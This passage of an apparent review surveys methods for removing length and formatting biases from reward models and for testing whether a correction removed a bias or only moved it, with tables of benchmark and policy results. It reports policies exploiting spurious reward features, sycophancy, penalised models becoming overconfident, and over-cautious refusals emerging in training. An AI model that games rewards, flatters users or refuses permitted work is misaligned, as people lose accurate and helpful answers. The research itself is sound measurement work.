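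For length, the researchers could avoid most of this problem by keeping the question and final answer the same in both groups. The correction narrowed the gap between concise and verbose solutions, whether a model had favoured or penalised verbosity. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Fein and colleagues used the corrected rewards to pick the best of 64 answers, but didn't train a policy with them. On maths problems, the average absolute correlation between reward and length among answers to the same question fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate of the selected answers rose for four of the five reward models. The probe did better than the fitted correction of Huang and colleagues on both AlpacaEval measures.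 But Fein and colleagues built a new probe for AlpacaEval from similar prompts, so a probe built from one kind of task may not be enough for others.

They consider a reward model's preference for the style of particular language models much harder to remove, because it mixes with judgements of content, depends on the prompt, and probably comes from several sources that no single direction captures. They support this mostly with argument rather than experiments. The failed correction they describe in detail concerns sycophancy, where they couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without losing agreement with users who were right or accepting other drawbacks. They didn't test lists, bold text or emojis.

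### Choosing which directions to remove

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, published in September, make the same kind of change to the final layer for seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. They train a sparse autoencoder on labelled Skywork pairs and tie one of its features to each attribute, using text measurements and, for most attributes, rewritten answers. The direction $C_a$ for attribute $a$ is the covariance between $h$ and that feature, and the new weights are

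$$w_a = w - \lambda_a\, \frac{w^\top C_a}{C_a^\top C_a}\, C_a$$

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Setting $\lambda_a = 1$ gives the projection that Fein and colleagues use. Liu and colleagues choose the $\lambda_a$ that changes rewards most without lowering accuracy on held-out Skywork pairs by more than a set amount.

For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how closely the rewards follow them and by how much each edit would change the rewards. It then applies one edit or a combination. This step needs answers and rewards but no preference labels. With 100 examples, the method made the same choice as with the full data in 89% of trials.

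Combined edits raised average accuracy across five reward models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Original | Retrained on RRM-style data | Combined edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench, seven biases | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

A reward model that penalises style has an advantage on all three benchmarks, including RM-Bench's Hard pairs. For Arena-StyleConflict, Liu and colleagues kept only pairs in which people rejected an answer that was at least 30% longer and had at least as much markdown, so a program that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. The gains therefore show that the edits weaken the preference for style, but not whether they go too far. Results on Easy pairs, or on Arena votes won by the longer answer, would help to show this.

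The policy results are more reassuring. Liu and colleagues trained two small policies using the original and edited versions of one reward model, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the answers. For Qwen3-4B, the original reward raised the average answer length from 274 words to 331, while the edited reward raised it only to 285 and gave higher quality (4.53 out of 10 instead of 4.29). For Llama-3.2-3B, answers averaged 291 words with the edited reward and 318 with the original, at the same quality. The evaluation covered verbosity and sycophancy, but not the number of lists or bold phrases.

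### Features and neurons inside the network

Sun and colleagues' SteerRM (March 2026) removes information about formatting earlier in the network, using sparse autoencoders that another team had already trained on the activations of a Llama model. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in markdown and a copy of each without the markup. Sun and colleagues then selected ten features that were consistently more active on the markdown version. When the reward model scores a new answer, SteerRM sets those features to zero and rebuilds the activations from the rest.

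Most of the candidate features were in the first few layers, and some had an obvious meaning. One responded to the double asterisks around bold text, and others responded to list markers, headings or code blocks.

Across six reward models, average accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 7.3 points on Hard and fell by 5.1 on Easy and 1.0 on Normal. By the earlier formulas, the lead for style fell from about 1.1 to 0.7. Length and detail probably explain some of the remaining lead, since a third of the Hard comparisons are between a short answer and a detailed one, both without markdown.

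Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler method, subtracting the average difference between markdown and plain activations at each layer. Average accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, and they conclude that effective debiasing requires sparse features. The experiment doesn't support a claim that broad. The method subtracts the same vector from every answer, so it also shifts plain answers away from markdown, which may produce activations that never occurred in the reward model's training. Sun and colleagues didn't test the projection used by Fein and colleagues, which removes only as much of a direction as each answer's activations contain.

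The ten features don't transfer safely between reward models. Those found in a Skywork model raised the Hard score of the Tülu 3 reward model from 33.9% to 62.3%, but lowered its Easy score from 91.9% to 54.2% and its overall score from 66.5% to 60.0%. Ten features chosen for Tülu 3 itself raised its overall score to 68.1%. Sun and colleagues didn't train a policy.

Shinoda and colleagues (April 2026) edit individual neurons without an autoencoder. They use 500 examples from RewardBench to find neurons whose activity rises or falls with length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text. When scoring new answers, they hold those neurons at their median values. This affects 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and 0.085% in FsfairX. They leave list formatting for future work.

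Accuracy hardly changed. On RM-Bench's Hard pairs, GRM rose from 45.7% to 47.6% and FsfairX fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. The researchers also labeled DPO data with each version of the reward models. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B with FsfairX. The win rates are from AlpacaEval, and the last two columns are averages for answers to MT-Bench questions.

| Reward used for DPO | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Characters | Bold markers |
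|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 48.4% | 40.2% | 1,323 | 14.8 |
| Original FsfairX | 55.3% | 58.6% | 1,612 | 18.6 |
| With a fixed length penalty | 61.0% | 54.6% | 1,346 | 15.3 |
| With the fitted length correction | 60.6% | 51.3% | 1,289 | 14.2 |
| With edited neurons | 57.8% | 60.5% | 1,611 | 18.4 |

Editing neurons linked to bold text barely reduced the policy's use of it. The two length corrections didn't target bold text, but they removed most or all of the increase in it because shorter answers have less room for it. Editing the neurons improved both win rates, while the length corrections lowered the ordinary win rate. But since the edit barely changed the format, removing format bias is unlikely to explain the improvement.

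### Comparing the corrections

The evidence best supports using two heads when a developer trains the reward model and can count the unwanted feature. For a reward model that is already trained, the evidence favors the probe for length and SteerRM for markdown. A higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee that any of these corrections will hold once a policy trains against the corrected reward.

| Method | Format features tested | Needed in advance | Effect on accuracy | Effect on a policy |
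|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads, for length | none | a length count; retraining | −0.9 points on held-out pairs | better answers at equal length |
| Two heads, for format | bold, lists | a count of each feature; retraining | near or above baseline on RewardBench | not tested |
| Fitted length correction | markdown, in a further test | many scored answers | +3.1 on RewardBench | shorter answers; mixed win rates |
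| Length-regularised DPO | none | a penalty per token | no separate reward model | near starting length; better at equal length |
| Probe projection | none | pairs differing in length | −0.8 on RewardBench 2 | best-of-64 only: slightly better |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | markdown as a whole | 500 pairs; a trained autoencoder | Hard +7.3, Easy −5.1 on RM-Bench | not tested |
| Neurons set to medians | bold, exclamation marks, paragraph breaks | 500 labelled examples; a count of each feature | almost none | better win rates; format almost unchanged |
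| Edits chosen for each dataset | formatting, emojis and exclamation marks | labelled pairs; rewrites; seven named attributes | +6.9 to +18.0 where style misleads | shorter answers; equal or better quality |

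## How can one tell that a bias was removed and not moved?

To tell whether a bias was removed or moved, a developer has to optimise a policy against the corrected reward and measure what else changed. Removing one bias from a reward can lead training to exploit a related one instead, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. In their main example, a length penalty made a model's answers shorter but also less accurate and slightly more confident. Their experiments target length, so extending this risk to lists, bold text and emojis is an inference.

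### A length penalty and its side effects

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that draws several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The reward was the score from Skywork-V2 Llama-3.1-8B minus a penalty for length:

$$\tilde r(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\,\frac{|y|}{100}$$

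Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. At $\lambda = 8$, an extra 50 tokens lowers an answer's score by four points. The experiment used three values of $\lambda$, with four random seeds for each. After 600 training steps, the models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 1,000 open questions from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, the models also stated how likely their answers were to be right.

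| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the later changes. At $\lambda = 4$, only the drop in length is clear. At $\lambda = 8$, TriviaQA accuracy and confidence also change by a statistically significant amount, but the size of the accuracy loss is uncertain (the 95% interval for accuracy is 29% to 52%).

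In Lamparth and colleagues' results, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 extra points and higher confidence for the other four, although they emphasise overconfidence.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that confidence rose because the length penalty further discouraged hedging. Models tend to write more when they are unsure because they hedge, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models already give hedged answers lower scores, even when the answers are correct. This doesn't obviously explain why the model also got more trivia questions wrong. Declining to answer would count as an error, but Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure whether the penalised model declined more often. They think this unlikely.

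They also checked whether the length penalty increased sycophancy. It might favour agreement, because in 14,375 responses by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged at fault in a conflict, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. But the trained models gave up correct answers under pushback about as often with the penalty as without it.

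### Why a benchmark can miss the problem

Many corrections estimate how strongly the reward depends on a feature $f$ and subtract that part:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - g\, f(x, y)$$

The slope $g$ comes from a regression on a fixed set of answers. Repeating the regression on the same answers after the correction gives a slope of exactly zero, whatever the correction does in training. The policy then writes new answers, and the reward for those may depend on the feature differently.

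Suppose two corrected reward models give identical scores to every answer in a benchmark that contains no emojis. Emojis don't affect the first model's scores, but the second model adds 0.3 points to any answer that has one. No analysis of the benchmark scores can distinguish the two models. But if the starting model uses emojis in 5% of its answers and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy under the first reward still uses them in 5%, while the best policy under the second uses them in 51%.

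Two rewards can rank all possible answers identically and still produce different policies. Benchmark accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but training also depends on how much higher it scores. Halving every score leaves accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling $\beta$. If a list adds 0.2 points and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy raises the share of answers with lists from 50% to 88%, or to only 73% if the scores are halved. Corrections often change the spread of the scores, so a policy may use fewer lists simply because the reward has less influence on it.

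### One correction, five outcomes

The same corrected reward can also help one policy and harm another. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with a simplified model in which the reward is a weighted sum of features and the starting model's features follow a bell curve. Removing a weight $a$ from feature $f$ then changes the trained policy's average for any other quantity $q$ by

$$\Delta q = -\frac{a}{\beta}\operatorname{Cov}(f, q)$$

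where the covariance is over the starting model's answers. (For a small correction, this is approximately true in general, if the covariance compares the current policy's answers to the same prompt.)

The table shows the formula applied to a reward that gives equal weight to length, lists and correctness, although true quality depends only on correctness. The correction removes the weight on length. Each row has a different starting model, and the last two columns describe how that model writes.

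| Outcome | True quality | Other spurious features | Correlation of length with lists | Correlation of length with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | rises | no change | 0 | −0.5 |
| Contaminated success | rises | at least one changes | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Substitution | falls or stays the same | at least one changes | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Overcorrection | falls | no change | 0 | 0.5 |
| No effect | no change | no change | 0 | 0 |

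The reward, the correction and the benchmark are the same in every row, so any score computed from the benchmark is also the same. This would be true even if the benchmark included the true quality of each answer. Therefore, no score computed from a fixed set of answers can guarantee that a correction succeeded.

The word "substitution" is slightly misleading in that row, because the trained policy uses *fewer* lists. This happens because the starting model's longer answers contain more of them. Any change in another spurious feature counts as substitution under the definition, even a reduction that a developer might welcome. Changing the 0.5 to −0.5 would make the policy use more lists without affecting the rest of the proof.

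The formula also doesn't contain the reward's weight on lists, so in this model lists would become more or less common by the same amount even if that weight were zero. The change is a side effect of how the starting model writes. Something similar may have happened in the GRPO experiment. If the starting model's shorter answers already sounded more confident, penalising length would make the model sound more confident even without a reward for confidence.

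### How much benchmarks can still tell

The proof shows that benchmark scores can mislead, but they can still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised policies against each. They judged the policies by treating the other reward models as the truth. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n and 0.61 with those of PPO. A higher score therefore makes a better policy more likely, although reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies.

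The proof also depends on the benchmark's answers differing from the starting model's. If they come from the starting model, a developer can estimate the trained policy's behaviour by weighting each answer in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$. This works poorly for features that the starting model rarely uses. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained initially used bold text in 0.4% of its answers, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about four examples.

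Lamparth and colleagues prove a matching positive result. Measuring the average change in true quality and in every other spurious feature, between the policies trained on the original and corrected rewards, is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which use the same quantities. It is harder to apply in practice, because the developer has to decide which features are spurious and find some measure of true quality. Averages can also hide a change, since a correction that removed lists from recipes and added them to essays could leave the overall list rate the same.

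### Two length corrections, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues retested the fitted curve from Huang and colleagues and the probe from Fein and colleagues. They used the same five reward models as Fein and colleagues to pick the best of 64 answers to each question.

On AlpacaEval questions, the fitted curve reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all answers were pooled. But among answers to the same question, which are the only ones best-of-64 compares, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The table shows these within-question correlations. The last column is the length-controlled win rate of answers picked with the correction against answers picked without it.

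| Reward model | Chat, before | Chat, after | Maths, before | Maths, after | Win rate on chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.30 | +0.02 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.06 | −0.10 | +0.03 | +0.15 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama-3.1-8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.02 | +0.11 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | −0.01 | +0.13 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | −0.02 | +0.07 | 51.2% |

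After the correction, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers on chat questions and longer ones on maths. The maths result is probably because hard problems tend to have long solutions that score badly. A correction curve fitted across problems would therefore raise the scores of longer solutions, even when comparing two solutions to the same problem. The accuracy of the maths answers selected with AllenAI's reward model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

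This experiment shows that a correction can look complete on pooled answers while length still affects selection. It doesn't show that the bias moved to other features, because Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure any. The changes in win rate were small, and the researchers used the same untuned correction strength for every reward model.

The probe reduced the within-question correlation on chat for every reward model, but the answers selected with AllenAI's model won only 46.2% of comparisons. A correction can therefore reduce the correlation it targets and still lead to worse answers.

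### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. None reported enough to establish success by their definition.

- In five, quality fell in at least one setting. For the fitted curve and the probe, that evidence comes from the retests.
- Twelve reported better policies but too little about other spurious features. Three of them tracked length, and one of those three also tracked refusals.
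- Thirteen didn't measure the correction's effect on a policy's quality, or didn't separate it from other changes.

None of the 30 measured how confident the trained policy's answers were. Most of these corrections may still have worked, since the survey shows only that the published evidence can't rule out the alternatives.

Some of the classifications are debatable. At one setting, the length penalty that Park and colleagues added to DPO lowered the win rate on summaries from about 56% to about 45%. They called the difference statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. Each figure comes from a single training run, so neither group can tell how much the results would vary between runs.

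*ODIN*, which uses separate heads for quality and length, is among the twelve and reports a significantly better policy. When *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* re-implemented it, the resulting policy won 28% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 31%. Its answers were about a fifth shorter, so the LLM judge's bias toward longer answers could have affected the result.

The survey doesn't include Zhang and colleagues' two-headed correction for bold text and lists. That correction would not have met the standard either, because it has no policy results. BiasReducer would also have failed to meet it, because its policy tests didn't count lists or bold phrases.

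### Does the same happen with formatting?

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote that format manipulation had been explored less than the exploitation of length. Lamparth and colleagues list formatting among the things a length penalty could redirect a policy toward, but they didn't measure whether this happened. Their training experiment used only one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and it capped answers at 256 tokens.

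Research on other features supports the idea that reducing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who trained three models with a length penalty and found over-cautious refusals late in training, but gave examples rather than counts. In image recognition, Li and colleagues (2023) found that training a classifier to ignore one misleading cue made it rely more on another.

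The closest evidence on format comes from OffsetBias, which is a reward model rather than a policy. Its debiasing training weakened the preference for bold text but strengthened the preference for lists. That training changed many things at once, so it isn't a clean test. Zhang and colleagues corrected only bold text or only lists in their two-headed model, which could have provided a clean test, but they reported the result only for the feature they corrected.

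The covariance formula suggests that penalising a feature should make the features that the starting model uses instead of it more common, and the features that the model uses along with it rarer. A model penalised for bullets might therefore switch to short paragraphs with bold openings. A model penalised for length should use less formatting, which fits the experiment by Shinoda and colleagues, where two length corrections removed most or all of the increase in bold text. A developer can estimate these relationships before training by drawing several answers to each prompt and counting the features in them.

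### A checklist for format corrections

Most of these steps adapt recommendations by Lamparth and colleagues to formatting. The separation of prompts by whether lists help is an addition.

1. Optimise against both the original and the corrected reward, using best-of-n or a short training run with the same settings and several seeds.
2. Count lists, headings, bold phrases, emojis and words in the resulting answers, and measure stated confidence and sycophancy.
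3. Test correctness on open questions as well as multiple-choice ones. MMLU alone would have missed the damage from the length penalty.
4. Repeat the comparison with at least two starting models from different families, preferably one that writes mostly prose and one that formats heavily.
5. Include prompts where lists help, such as recipes, and prompts where they do harm, such as arguments and condolences. Report the two groups separately.
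6. If quality falls, try the correction at a quarter, half and three quarters of its strength. If one of these improves on the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature was probably contributing something useful.
7. Report the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction, because a smaller spread weakens training.

The judge of quality should not share the reward model's biases. An LLM judge biased toward markdown, for example, could give a policy a lower score just for using less of it. Human readers are the better choice for the prompts in step 5.

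These tests are affordable for a small model. Lamparth and colleagues ran their local experiments, including the 12 training runs, on single GPUs that they rented or owned. But the tests need enough answers to detect a change. By default, Lamparth and colleagues treat a change as zero if it is within the sampling error, so a smaller sample makes them more likely to conclude that nothing else moved. Reliably detecting a rise in the list rate from 50% to 55% takes roughly 1,600 answers from each policy, and more if results vary between seeds. A developer should therefore decide in advance how large a change would matter and collect enough answers to detect it.
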